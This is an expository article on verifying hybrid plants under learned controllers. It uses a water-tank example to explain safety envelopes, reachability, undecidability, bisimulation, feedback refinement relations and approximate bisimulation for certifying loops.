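# Can a non-learned safety envelope certify a learned controller? Compositional bisimulation and the verification of hybrid plants

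## The plant, the learned controller and the safety envelope

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the sensors, software and actuators that control it. The official US definition, NIST's *cyber-physical systems CPS*, includes traffic management, factories and energy supply. In many of these systems, some quantities change smoothly while others switch between fixed states. For example, the level in a tank rises and falls smoothly, but the valve that feeds the tank is either open or closed. A physical process that combines both kinds of change is called a hybrid plant. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on formally verifying such plants, which means proving mathematically that no possible behaviour breaks a stated requirement.

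The controllers in that early work were mostly short programs that one engineer wrote and another could read. A learned controller chooses commands by a rule obtained from data or from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The rule often consists of thousands of numerical weights, and an engineer can learn very little by reading them. Engineers can use such a controller without trusting it by putting a safety envelope between it and the actuator. The envelope is a non-learned component that either lets a command reach the actuator or hands control to a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

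At least one chemical plant already runs roughly this way. In Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in a distillation column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In January 2022 a reinforcement-learning controller took over and ran the column for 35 days, according to its supplier, Yokogawa (2022). Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that the controller has worked for more than four years inside rule-based limits, with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. A manager at the plant's owner told a conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that operators at first phoned to ask whether they could switch the controller off, because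 it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

These accounts come from the vendor and its customer, and they describe a controller that behaved well. They do not prove that the limits and interlocks would have held the level if the controller had behaved badly. The requirements for such a proof are easier to see in a system smaller than a distillation column.

### A tank as a hybrid automaton

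The plant here is a tank with one inlet valve, a simplified variant of an example by Goran Frehse, Zhi Han and Bruce Krogh. With the valve open, the level rises at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second. With the valve closed, it falls at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, because water drains continuously from the bottom. The exact rate depends on supply pressure and demand, which the operators do not set. The level must stay between 1 m and 9 m. These numbers are illustrative.

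The standard model for such a plant is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations or rate bounds, and jumps between them. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) defines its state as the current mode and the current values of the continuous variables. A run alternates between letting time pass inside a mode and jumping to another.

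| Ingredient | What it fixes | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | the discrete part of the state | valve open, valve closed |
| Flow | how the variables change while the mode lasts | rise at 0.1 to 0.3 m/s, fall at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s |
| Invariant | the condition under which the automaton may stay in the mode | none |
| Guard | when a jump may happen | a command to open or close has arrived |
| Reset | what the jump does to the variables | the level stays as it was |

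The missing invariant is deliberate. An automaton has to leave a mode before the mode's invariant becomes false, so an invariant of "level at most 9 m" would remove every overflow from the model, even though real water keeps rising past 9 m. Including it would mean assuming what needs to be proved.

The flows determine the range of levels the water can reach. If the level starts at *h* and the valve stays open for *t* seconds, the level will be between *h* + 0.1*t* and *h* + 0.3*t*. Starting from 5 m, the water takes 13.3 to 40 seconds to rise to 9 m with the valve open, and 20 to 40 seconds to fall to 1 m with it closed.

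Invariants and resets matter more once the model includes a controller. Alur and colleagues model another tank, where the water rises by 1 inch per second when the pump is on and falls by 2 inches per second when it is off. A monitor signals "off" at 10 inches and "on" at 5 inches, and each signal takes 2 seconds to have an effect. Their automaton has four modes: pump on, pump on with an off-signal pending, pump off, and pump off with an on-signal pending. Sending a signal resets a clock *x* to zero. Each pending mode has the invariant that *x* is at most 2, which forces the pump to switch no later than 2 seconds after the signal.

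### Safe states, reachable states and inductive invariants

The safe set contains the states that violate no safety requirement. For the tank, it contains every state with a level between 1 m and 9 m, whatever the valve is doing. A state is reachable if some run leads to it from an initial state. The plant is safe when every reachable state is in the safe set.

Testing can cover only a sample of a plant's possible runs. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes a hybrid automaton as an infinite-state machine. The tank is an example, since its initial level can be any real number in a range, its inflow can follow any curve within its bounds, and a run can continue indefinitely. If the controller may also vary, and issues an "open" or "close" command every second, there are 2^3600 possible command sequences in a single hour, a number with 1,084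 digits. Testers usually assume that nearby runs behave alike. That is reasonable for water, but a learned controller may issue "close" at 6.20 m and "open" at 6.21 m. The 840 hours at Yokkaichi count as only one run, though they would have included 3,360 valve adjustments at the operators' old pace.

A proof avoids this problem by working with sets of states. An inductive invariant is a set that contains every initial state and that no flow or jump can leave. (It has to be found, unlike a mode's invariant, which is part of the model.) If an inductive invariant lies inside the safe set, then by induction on its steps, every run is safe however long it lasts.

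The monitored tank gives a small worked case. Its requirement is a level between 1 and 12 inches, and that condition alone is not inductive. If the pump is running at 12 inches and the off-signal has only just gone out, the water climbs to 14. A stronger description works:

- pump on, nothing pending: the level is between 1 and 10 inches;
- off-signal sent *x* seconds ago: the level is exactly 10 + *x*;
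- pump off, nothing pending: the level is between 5 and 12 inches;
- on-signal sent *x* seconds ago: the level is exactly 5 − 2*x*.

Since *x* never exceeds 2, the pump switches off at 12 inches and on again at 1 inch. Each line leads only to the next, and the last leads back to the first. Alur and colleagues used a program to derive bounds of this kind in 0.4 seconds. It started from the initial states, added all the states they could reach, and extrapolated so that the computation would end. Such a procedure produces an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more.

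If the commands are unrestricted, no set of safe states for the metric tank can be inductive. From any safe level, a controller that holds the valve open takes the water to 9 m within 80 seconds and then past it. Something has to restrict the commands early enough to prevent this. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already going too fast to brake in time. If the tank's valve needed one second to close, a level of 8.9 m with the valve open would be a similar case, because the water would still be at a safe level but could reach 9.2 m a second later. The recoverable set consists of the safe states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe from then on. An envelope has to guard that set, which may be smaller than the safe set.

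### Why no algorithm settles every case

Exact reachability is undecidable for general hybrid automata, which means no algorithm can determine, for every automaton and every state, whether the automaton can reach that state. The proofs use two-counter machines, which are simple computers with two whole-number counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a machine will halt. Alur and colleagues build a hybrid automaton that imitates one, storing the count *n* as a clock reading of 1/2^*n*, so that raising the count by one halves the reading. The automaton can reach a certain state if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid automata would also decide halting.

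Even a simple plant can fall outside the class of models for which reachability is known to be decidable. Henzinger and colleagues give an algorithm for automata whose variables have interval rates, like the tank's, under two restrictions. The model must never compare two variables that have different rate bounds, and a variable must be given a new value whenever its rate bounds change. Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable, even for a model with ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch. The tank violates the second restriction, because closing a valve changes the rate but the water level continues from its current value. A single tank is still easy to work out by hand, but the algorithm's guarantee does not extend to networks of tanks, timers and controllers.

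A learned controller can cause the same difficulty even when the plant is trivial. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) connect a neural network with three inputs and three outputs to a plant that only copies each command into its next state. The network computes one step of a two-counter machine and the loop repeats that step, so reachability is undecidable.

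A safety proof for a particular plant is still possible. It does not need the exact reachable set, since an over-approximation that contains no unsafe states is enough. However, an over-approximation can cause false alarms, because it may include unsafe states that the real system cannot reach. Kresse and colleagues therefore warn that a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe.

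### The loop, and two meanings of "certify"

A sensor reads the water level, and the learned controller proposes "open" or "close". The envelope checks the proposal against the level and either admits it or replaces it with the fallback's command. The valve moves, the water responds, and the sensor reads the level again.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for proposals from any source, including language-model planners. It requires that the proposing component have no other channel to the actuator, and that the set of admissible commands not depend on content the component supplies. A maintenance port that let the controller write directly to the valve would invalidate the argument.

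*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, distinguishes envelopes that switch to a backup controller from envelopes that alter the command gradually, subject to the safety constraints. This difference disappears for a valve with two positions, but it matters in plants that have both continuous inputs and mode switches. In such plants, the filter in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) can correct either kind of command and does not otherwise override the given policy.

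With an envelope in the loop, "certified" can mean either that the learned controller is safe by itself or that the loop with the envelope is safe. Kresse and colleagues define the first sense exactly. A controller is certified safe up to some horizon if an over-approximation of all the states that controller and plant reach together contains no unsafe state. The horizon becomes unlimited once the states possible at one step include all those possible at the next. Such a certificate applies to one controller with one set of weights, so retraining requires a new one. For the second sense, Wan and colleagues want the safety case to attach to the gate, so that engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument.

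A controller's safety on its own neither implies nor follows from the safety of the loop that includes the envelope. A controller that always commands "open" floods the tank when it runs alone but is harmless behind a sound envelope. A controller that is safe on its own can become part of an unsafe loop if the envelope switches to a fallback that closes the valve and never reopens it.

A learned controller that performs well with a safety filter can perform much worse without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...*, trained agents to dock a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions with a safety filter active. In one configuration, the agents succeeded in 92% of trials with the filter on and 34% with it off. Success meant docking without a crash, so these figures do not separate safety from competence.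 A likely explanation for the drop is that when the filter overrode a command during training, the data still paired the agent's original command with the reward that followed from the corrected one. The agent could therefore be rewarded for commands that never reached the thrusters.

Not all agents depended on the filter. On a pendulum task the agents did equally well with and without the filter, and in three-dimensional docking a small penalty for triggering it produced agents that succeeded in 89% of trials with it and 92% without. Hamilton and colleagues attributed much of the variation to the random seed. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy without its filter kept the system safe in only 21.53% of cases. That filter is learned, so the figure doesn't count for or against rule-based envelopes, but it shows that a safe loop can be weak evidence that the policy inside it is safe.

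### The question

A hybrid plant *P* has a set of initial states and a set *U* of unsafe states. The envelope *E* includes its fallback, and an interface fixes which commands a controller may send and when. In the joint model *P* ∥ *E* ∥ *C*, a controller *C* proposes commands. Can one prove, from *P*, *E* and the interface alone, that for every controller *C* that respects the interface, no reachable state of *P* ∥ *E* ∥ *C* lies in *U*?

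Real plants are too large to treat in one piece, so we also need to know whether the proof can be compositional, going component by component and replacing detailed models with simpler ones. Relations such as bisimulation, under which each of two models can match every step of the other, would justify these replacements. We also need to know which premises of the proof hold for any *C*, and which require a description of *C* that may be unavailable. For the tank, the question is whether the level stays between 1 m and 9 m whatever sequence of "open" and "close" the learned controller proposes.

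## Simulation, bisimulation and relations that respect commands

Engineers who replace a detailed model of a plant with a simpler one need to know which conclusions about the simpler model also hold for the plant. They can determine this with simulation and bisimulation relations, which compare the two models step by step. These relations, which computer scientists devised for concurrent programs, need some adjustment when the steps are commands that a separate controller chooses.

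### Matching steps

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and labelled steps between states. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, turns a hybrid automaton into such a system by treating each jump as a step labelled with its event, and each lapse of time within a mode as a step labelled with its duration. From 5 m with the valve open, the tank has a step labelled "2 seconds" to every level between 5.2 and 5.6 m, and a step labelled "close" to the state with the same level and the valve closed. Henzinger also defines a time-abstract version, in which all lapses of time carry the same label.

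Let *P* be the plant and *A* a simpler model of it. A set *R* of pairs (*p*, *a*), each with one state from *P* and one from *A*, is a simulation of *P* by *A* if it meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state of *P* forms a pair with some initial state of *A*.
2. The two states in a pair agree on whatever the requirement mentions. In particular, if *p* is unsafe, so is *a*.
3. For every pair (*p*, *a*) and every step from *p* to some *p*′, there exists a step from *a* with the same label to some *a*′ such that (*p*′, *a*′) is also a pair.

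When such a set exists, *A* is an over-approximation of *P*, and if *A* has no reachable unsafe state, neither does *P*. Suppose that *P* could reach an unsafe state *p*ₙ through a run *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. Condition 1 gives an initial state *a*₀ that forms a pair with *p*₀. Condition 3 gives a step from *a*₀ to a state *a*₁ that forms a pair with *p*₁, and so on up to *a*ₙ. By condition 2, *a*ₙ is unsafe, so *A* can reach an unsafe state too.

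The converse fails. Suppose the tank starts at 5 m and the valve stays closed for 20 seconds. The level ends between 1 and 3 m. A cruder model might leave out the valve and allow any rate of change from −0.2 to 0.3 metres per second. That model simulates the tank, but its levels after 20 seconds range from 1 to 11 m, so it gives a false alarm about an overflow.

A bisimulation rules out such false alarms. It is a set of pairs that meets the three conditions in both directions, so every step of *A* also has a match in *P*. By the same argument, an unsafe run of *A* then gives an unsafe run of *P*, so a failed safety proof on the abstraction means that the plant itself can fail.

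Bisimulation is stronger than plain reachability requires, since for reachability the two models only need to allow the same sequences of labels and observations. The extra strength matters once something has to act on the plant. Compare a sound valve with one that sometimes jams when it opens and can never close again, where no label records the jam. Both valves allow the same sequences of openings and closings, because the faulty valve may happen not to jam. Each model even simulates the other. They are not bisimilar, however, because after "open" the faulty valve may be in a state with no "close" step, and the sound valve has no such state. Van der Schaft (2004) makes the general point in *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation* that bisimulation is the same as equal external behaviour for deterministic systems, but is finer for non-deterministic ones and captures deadlocks of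 this kind.

### Bisimulation for continuous and switching plants

Van der Schaft studies plants described by linear differential equations with an input *u*, a disturbance *d* and an output *y*. In the tank, these would be the valve command, the supply pressure and the level. Van der Schaft's definition gives both models the same input, so only the disturbance can be chosen to make them match. For every disturbance acting on the first model, some disturbance on the second must keep the states paired and the outputs equal, and the same must hold with the models exchanged.

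*Bisimulation relations for dynamical, control, and hybrid systems* (Haghverdi, Tabuada and Pappas, 2005) gave a single notion of bisimulation that covers discrete, continuous and hybrid systems. A year earlier, *Bisimulation Theory for Switching Linear Systems* (Pola, van der Schaft and Di Benedetto, 2004) extended van der Schaft's definition to plants that switch between several sets of linear equations, and gave a procedure that finds the largest bisimulation between two such plants in finitely many steps. The reduced model may have fewer continuous variables, but it still has infinitely many states.

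In this switching model the continuous input is again common to both systems, but the events that change the mode are disturbances. If an engineer modelled the tank this way, "open" and "close" would be disturbances, so a step that follows "open" in one tank could match a step that follows "close" in the other, as long as the outputs agreed. The definition is sound for comparing plants whose switching nobody controls, but it is too permissive for an envelope that works by switching a valve.

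### Partition refinement on the tank

When a bisimulation with finitely many classes exists, partition refinement can find it. The procedure first groups states into blocks according to what the requirement mentions. Then it picks a block and a label and finds the block's predecessors, the states from which some step with that label leads into the block. It splits any block that contains both predecessors and other states, separating the two. It stops when no more splits are possible, and the blocks become the states of the abstraction.

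Suppose a command reaches the tank once a second and sets the valve's position for that second. "Open" then leads from a level *h* to any level between *h* + 0.1 and *h* + 0.3, and "close" to any level between *h* − 0.2 and *h* − 0.1. A run ends as soon as the level becomes unsafe. The initial blocks are "below 1 m", "1 to 9 m" and "above 9 m".

"Open" can cause an overflow from any level above 8.7 m and always causes one from above 8.9 m, so the safe block splits at both levels. "Close" can take the level below 1 m from anywhere under 1.2 m and always does so from under 1.1 m, which adds two more cuts. The safe range now has five blocks. The next round uses these blocks as targets and adds cuts at 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8 m at the upper end.

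The process ends when each multiple of 10 cm from 1 to 9 m, and each gap between neighbouring multiples, is its own block. There are 81 of these marks and 80 gaps, which with the two unsafe blocks makes 163. No further split is possible, because all the levels in a gap now behave alike. For example, from anywhere strictly between 5.0 and 5.1 m, "open" can lead only to the marks at 5.2 and 5.3 m and the three gaps between 5.1 and 5.4 m. Any question about which levels the tank can reach under one command per second can now be answered by searching 163 states.

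In the time-abstract version, the labels don't record how long a step lasts. If commands can come at any moment, refinement on the tank stops immediately with six blocks, one for each combination of valve position and initial level range. This model is a correct bisimulation, but it is useless for timing an intervention. From 2 m with the valve open, a single step may last a minute and take the level past 9 m.

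### Where refinement ends

Refinement ended on the sampled tank because the rates and limits are all multiples of 0.1. Henzinger and Kopke (1997), in *Discrete-time control for rectangular hybrid automata*, proved more generally that rectangular automata, whose variables have interval rates like the tank's, have finite bisimilarity quotients if control switches happen only at whole-number times. This holds even when the rate bounds change from mode to mode. The tank falls outside the 1998 decidability theorem because its level never resets, but an algorithm exists for plants like it if the sampling time is fixed. Henzinger and Kopke's method for finding a controller takes exponential time, and they showed that no method can do fundamentally better. The state count also multiplies with each component, so three independent tanks would need 163³ states, about 4.3 million.

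With switching at arbitrary moments, refinement may never end. For example, two timers, *x* and *y*, might each run at an unsteady rate between 1 and 2, ring on reaching 1 and restart from 0. If *x* has just restarted, both can ring together only if *y* is at ½ or less, so *y* needs a cut at ½ and, by symmetry, so does *x*. In the same situation, *x* can be above ½ when *y* next rings only if *y* is now below ¾, so a cut is also needed at ¾. This leads to another at ⅝ and then another at 11/16. Each cut *c* produces one at 1 − *c*/2, and the sequence never repeats. With exact clocks, each cut *c* would produce one at 1 − *c*, so starting from 0 would give only the cuts 0 and 1.

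These timers form an initialised rectangular automaton, the kind that the 1998 theorem covers, because their rate bounds never change. Partition refinement does not always end on such automata. *Computing Simulations on Finite and Infinite Graphs* shows that with two variables they can have infinitely many bisimulation classes but still finitely many classes under mutual simulation. In general, they can have infinitely many of the latter too. Henzinger and Kopke (1996) proved in *State equivalences for rectangular hybrid automata* that there can be no two different states that simulate each other. Reachability is still decidable, because Henzinger and colleagues translate an initialised rectangular automaton with *n* variables into a timed automaton with 2*n* + 1 clocks that accepts the same timed sequences of events, and refinement does end on the timed automaton.

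| Class of plant | Restriction | Does partition refinement end? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1 | yes |
| Initialised rectangular automata | interval rates; new value whenever the rate bounds change | not always, though reachability is decidable |
| Rectangular automata with sampled control | interval rates; mode changes only at whole-number times | yes |
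| O-minimal systems | well-behaved flows; jumps discard the old values | yes, if a computer can carry out each split |

*O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000) proves the result in the last row. "O-minimal" refers to a family of formulas in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals, so a definable flow cannot cross a boundary infinitely often. The flows can be much more complicated than the tank's, but the values after a jump cannot depend on the values before it. The theorem is therefore of little help with plants that store something, as a tank does. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) describes a general trade-off in which one must restrict either the continuous motion or the jumps to obtain a discrete abstraction that preserves temporal properties.

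### Stability

*Stability Preserving Simulations and Bisimulations for Hybrid Systems* (2015) shows that even a perfect bisimulation does not preserve stability, which control engineers usually want. A trajectory is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. Stronger versions of bisimulation that add continuity conditions do not preserve stability either.

For example, let *x* be a positive quantity that decays according to d*x*/d*t* = −*x*, and pair each value of *x* with *z* = 1/*x*. Then *z* grows according to d*z*/d*t* = *z*. Every movement of one system matches a movement of the other, and the pairing is continuous in both directions. But neighbouring values of *x* converge over time, while neighbouring values of *z* diverge. The 2015 article fixes the definition by requiring uniform continuity, which prevents the pairing from turning arbitrarily small differences into large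 ones.

The gap is tolerable for a safety envelope, because "between 1 m and 9 m" restricts which states the tank may reach. Proving that the tank stays within those limits does not show that the level will settle.

### Two faulty tanks

So far the comparison has treated commands like any other label. Suppose an electrician has wired the tank's valve in reverse, so that "open" closes it and "close" opens it. If the labels record only that some command arrived, the reversed tank and the normal one are bisimilar. Pairing states with the same water level and valve position gives a bisimulation, because any valve movement in one tank is available in the other through the opposite signal. The two tanks can therefore reach the same levels, but a fallback that sends "close" at 8.7 m protects the normal tank and floods the reversed one. If the labels include the command names, the tanks are no longer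 bisimilar, because after "close" the water falls in the normal tank and rises in the reversed one.

Matching steps by name does not catch every fault. A tank whose valve cannot close can be modelled by deleting the "close" step from the normal tank. Every remaining step is also a step of the normal tank with the same label, so the normal tank simulates the stuck one. The safety theorem still holds, so if no sequence of commands could make the normal tank overflow, none could make the stuck one overflow. But the normal tank can overflow, and the fallback that prevents this needs "close", which the stuck tank lacks.

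The stuck model can yield a safety proof that does not hold for the real tank. When the envelope sends "close" at 8.7 m, the model has no step with that label, so the run ends with the water at a safe level, while in the real tank the water keeps rising. An engineer who modelled the fault as a "close" step that leaves the valve open would have found the problem, because the normal tank has no such step.

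Bisimulation with command names rejects both faulty tanks, but it is often too strict to be practical because it also rejects every abstraction cruder than the plant. An envelope needs a relation that accepts crude models and still rejects both faulty tanks.

### Alternating simulation

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi took a step towards such a relation in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998). They treated each step of a system as a move in a game between its components. For a plant, the controller picks a command, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that command allows. Their relation, alternating simulation, treats these two choices differently. A computer can check it in polynomial time on finite systems, whereas comparing whole traces in the corresponding way takes exponential time in the worst case.

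In the form used for control, a set of pairs (*p*, *a*) of plant and abstract states is an alternating simulation if, for every pair:

- **for every** command *v* that the abstraction accepts in *a*,
- **there exists** a command *u* that the plant accepts in *p*, such that
- **for every** outcome *p*′ of *u* in the plant,
- **there exists** an outcome *a*′ of *v* in the abstraction that forms a pair with *p*′.

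The stuck tank fails this test against the normal model because the abstract level falls when *v* is "close", but no command makes the stuck tank's level fall. The reversed tank passes because, when *v* is "close", one can choose *u* to be "open".

That is the right answer for many purposes. An engineer who designs a controller on the abstraction can add a translator that turns each abstract command into a suitable plant command. For the reversed tank, the translator would swap the two signals. The second line of the definition guarantees that a suitable command exists.

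A learned controller sends whatever signal its weights produce, without choosing one that behaves like the abstract command. If it sends "open", the envelope has to decide whether that particular signal may go to that particular valve. The relation therefore has to cover the command that was actually sent, because knowing that some other signal would have behaved like the abstract "open" doesn't help with that decision.

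### Feedback refinement relations

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, proposed a relation that keeps the command fixed. A set of pairs is a feedback refinement relation if every plant state belongs to at least one pair and, for every pair (*p*, *a*) and every command *u* that the abstraction accepts in *a*:

- the plant also accepts *u* in *p*;
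- **for every** outcome *p*′ of *u* in the plant, and **for every** abstract state *a*′ that forms a pair with *p*′, the abstraction allows *a*′ as an outcome of *u*.

The definition no longer contains "there exists". The first condition rules out the stuck tank, because the normal model accepts "close" and the stuck tank does not. The second rules out the reversed tank, because its level rises after "close", which the normal model does not allow. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) restates the definition for the case where a map assigns exactly one abstract state to each plant state, and classifies the relation as a special case of alternating simulation.

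| Relation to the normal tank | Reversed valve | Valve that cannot close |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, command names ignored | accepts | accepts |
| Bisimulation, command names ignored | accepts | rejects |
| Simulation, command names kept | rejects | accepts if the model has no "close" step |
| Bisimulation, command names kept | rejects | rejects |
| Alternating simulation | accepts | rejects |
| Feedback refinement | rejects | rejects |

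Unlike a bisimulation, feedback refinement allows a crude abstraction. The safe range of the sampled tank can be divided into 16 cells of half a metre instead of 161 blocks. From the cell between 5.0 and 5.5 m, "open" can lead to levels between 5.1 and 5.8 m, so the abstraction lists that cell and the next one up as possible outcomes. If it lists every possible outcome for each cell and command, the relation holds. The abstraction loses some precision, as crude ones usually do. In the top cell, from 8.5 to 9 m, it allows an overflow after "open" at any level, although the real tank cannot overflow within a second from 8.6 m.

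Reissig and colleagues made two criticisms of alternating simulation that are relevant to envelopes. One is that the translator may need to know the exact state of the plant. In one of their examples, two plant states correspond to the same abstract state, but reaching the target requires command 1 from one and command 0 from the other. Alternating simulation holds because a suitable command exists in each case, but a controller that receives only the abstract state cannot determine which command to send. The same problem would arise in a depot with both normal and reversed tanks if the level sensor did not indicate how each tank was wired.

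They also object that the refined controller may have to contain the whole abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. This counts against an obvious way of rescuing alternating simulation, which is to let the learned controller issue abstract commands and put a translator behind it. This can work, but the translator becomes part of the envelope, and someone has to verify it.

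Feedback refinement is especially useful here because its guarantee covers every controller that fits the abstraction. Roughly, a controller fits if it reads the abstract state and does not continue after sending a command the abstraction cannot execute. Reissig and colleagues prove that when such a controller runs the real plant, every resulting behaviour is one that the abstraction also allows. They also prove the converse, that if a relation is not a feedback refinement relation, some controller that fits will produce a behaviour on the plant that the abstraction does not allow.

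A neural network that reads the level to the millimetre does not fit this description, since the abstraction records only which cell the level is in. The theorem can instead be applied to the envelope, treated as a controller that permits certain commands in each cell and leaves the choice among them open. The network makes that choice by whatever rule its training produced, and the theorem already covers every behaviour that results.

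The fallback only needs some command that keeps the plant safe whatever the environment does, and its designer can choose that command freely, so alternating simulation would be enough for it. Feedback refinement is needed for the learned controller's commands that the envelope lets through.

### Permitting more commands

Two papers from 2026 loosen alternating simulation in different ways. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, consider a vehicle with limited acceleration and an abstraction that takes velocity as its command. If the abstract command changes abruptly, the vehicle cannot keep up, and the two models diverge. Their relation, which allows a bounded distance between the models, therefore replaces the opening "for every abstract command" with "there exists an abstract command".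 This tolerates a larger mismatch and suits a designer who also chooses the abstract commands. It does not help with a learned controller, because the controller's commands may be the abrupt ones that the weaker relation no longer covers.

Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, instead strengthen the requirement on the plant's commands. In a monotone system, a higher state, a larger command or a larger disturbance never leads to a lower next state. A tank whose inlet valve can open partway is an example, since opening the valve further never leaves less water in the tank. An earlier relation required that, for each abstract command *v*, some plant command have matching outcomes. The new one requires this of every plant command up to *v*. If the abstraction shows that a 60% opening won't make the tank overflow from a given water level,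 no smaller opening will either. Saoud and colleagues say they chose this condition to make the refined controller "more permissive", and it lets a learned controller choose any opening up to the verified limit.

Building a pair of abstractions also reduces the problem of false alarms. If a controller exists for the upper abstraction, one exists for the plant, and if none exists for the lower abstraction, the plant has none either and the failure is genuine. When only the lower abstraction has a controller, the question remains undecided, but a finer grid narrows the gap between the two abstractions by a provable amount.

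The method handles only requirements that still hold when every level is lower, such as "never above 9 m". A mirror-image version would handle "never below 1 m", but the tank has to meet both requirements. Two separate abstractions would give an upper and a lower limit for the valve opening at each level, but neither relation guarantees that the lower limit is below the upper one.

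## Approximate bisimulation and safety margins

Exact bisimulation requires equal outputs, so when the output is a real number, a small modelling error can rule it out. Suppose an engineer models the tank's level as rising at 0.2 metres per second, and the true rate is 0.2001. By the time the water has climbed from 1 m to 9 m, the two levels differ by 4 mm. The model is good enough for practical use, but no exact bisimulation relates it to the tank.

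Antoine Girard and George Pappas relaxed the definition in 2007 by requiring outputs to be close instead of equal. A set *R* of pairs (*p*, *a*) of plant and abstract states is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if, for every pair:

- the outputs of *p* and *a* differ by at most ε;
- for every step from *p* to some *p*′, there exists a step from *a* with the same label to some *a*′ such that (*p*′, *a*′) is in *R*;
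- for every step from *a* to some *a*′, there exists such a step from *p*.

Every initial state of either model must also be related to an initial state of the other. The overview *Approximate Bisimulation* treats the exact relations as the case where the distance is zero.

Since each step leads back into *R*, the bound ε holds for runs of any length. The need to return to *R* at each step also makes *R* harder to find. *R* cannot simply contain all pairs of levels within 5 mm of each other, because two levels exactly 5 mm apart that rise at different rates may be further apart a moment later.

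### Bisimulation functions

Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, gives a way to find suitable pairs. For a plant that moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*), a bisimulation function *V* assigns a non-negative number to each pair of states and meets two conditions:

1. ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *V*(*x*, *x*′), so *V* is never smaller than the distance between the states.
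2. When *x* moves under input *u* and *x*′ under input *u*′, d*V*/d*t* ≤ −λ*V* + γ‖*u* − *u*′‖.

The decay rate λ must be positive, and the input gain γ must be nonnegative. Both are constants that apply to all states and inputs.

A bound on the distance between two trajectories follows in a few lines. Let *D* be the largest difference that ever occurs between the two inputs. Then d*V*/d*t* + λ*V* ≤ γ*D*, and multiplying by e^(λ*t*) turns the left side into the derivative of e^(λ*t*)*V*. Integrating from 0 to *t* and dividing by e^(λ*t*) gives

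*V*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λ*t*) *V*(0) + (γ/λ)(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) *D*.

The bracket is never more than 1, so by the first condition

‖*x*(*t*) − *x*′(*t*)‖ ≤ e^(−λ*t*) *V*(*x*(0), *x*′(0)) + (γ/λ) *D*.

For example, in a variant of the tank, the outflow grows with the level because deeper water pushes harder on the drain. Suppose the level follows d*h*/d*t* = −*h* + 0.5*u*, where *u* is the inlet setting. (The numbers are illustrative, and a real tank of this size would respond more slowly.) If *u* stays at 10, the level settles at 5 m wherever it starts. With *V* = |*h* − *h*′|, the conditions hold for λ = 1 per second and γ = 0.5. Girard requires a smooth *V*. This one has a corner at zero, but the bound still holds.

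*D* is zero when the commands are identical. An initial gap of 0.4 m then shrinks to 0.4 × e^(−2), or about 0.05 m, after 2 seconds, and to less than 3 mm after 5 seconds. The second term remains if the commands differ, as they may when a learned controller reacts to small differences in level.

### Using the margin

Suppose an abstraction matches the tank with precision 0.4 m, and a proof shows that the abstract level always stays between 1.4 and 8.6 m. Every run of the tank has an abstract run within 0.4 m of it at every moment, so the real level stays between 1 and 9 m. Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, instead start from the unsafe set and enlarge it by the precision.

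As with exact relations, the safety proof needs only the direction from plant to abstraction. The other direction can prove that the plant is unsafe. If the abstract level can exceed 9.4 m, the real tank can exceed 9 m. If the highest abstract level is between 8.6 and 9.4 m, a more precise abstraction is needed to determine whether the tank is safe.

When only one limit matters, a one-sided relation is enough. For monotone systems, Saoud and colleagues define a relation under which the plant's output never exceeds the abstract output by more than ε. An abstract level below 8.6 m would then rule out an overflow, but it would not show that the plant's level stays above the lower limit.

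A decaying gap also makes simulations more informative. In the tank with level-dependent outflow, one simulated run from 5 m approximates every run that starts between 4.6 and 5.4 m under the same commands, to within 6 cm after 2 seconds. Ten such runs cover the infinitely many initial levels between 1 and 9 m, but not the 2^3600 command sequences possible in an hour.

Mode switches add further conditions. Girard, Julius and Pappas set the distance between states in different modes to infinity, so a state with the valve open never approximates one with the valve closed. Wherever the plant can jump, every abstract state paired with the plant's state must be able to jump too, and the jump must not push the two states too far apart. The tank easily meets the last condition because its level does not change when the valve moves.

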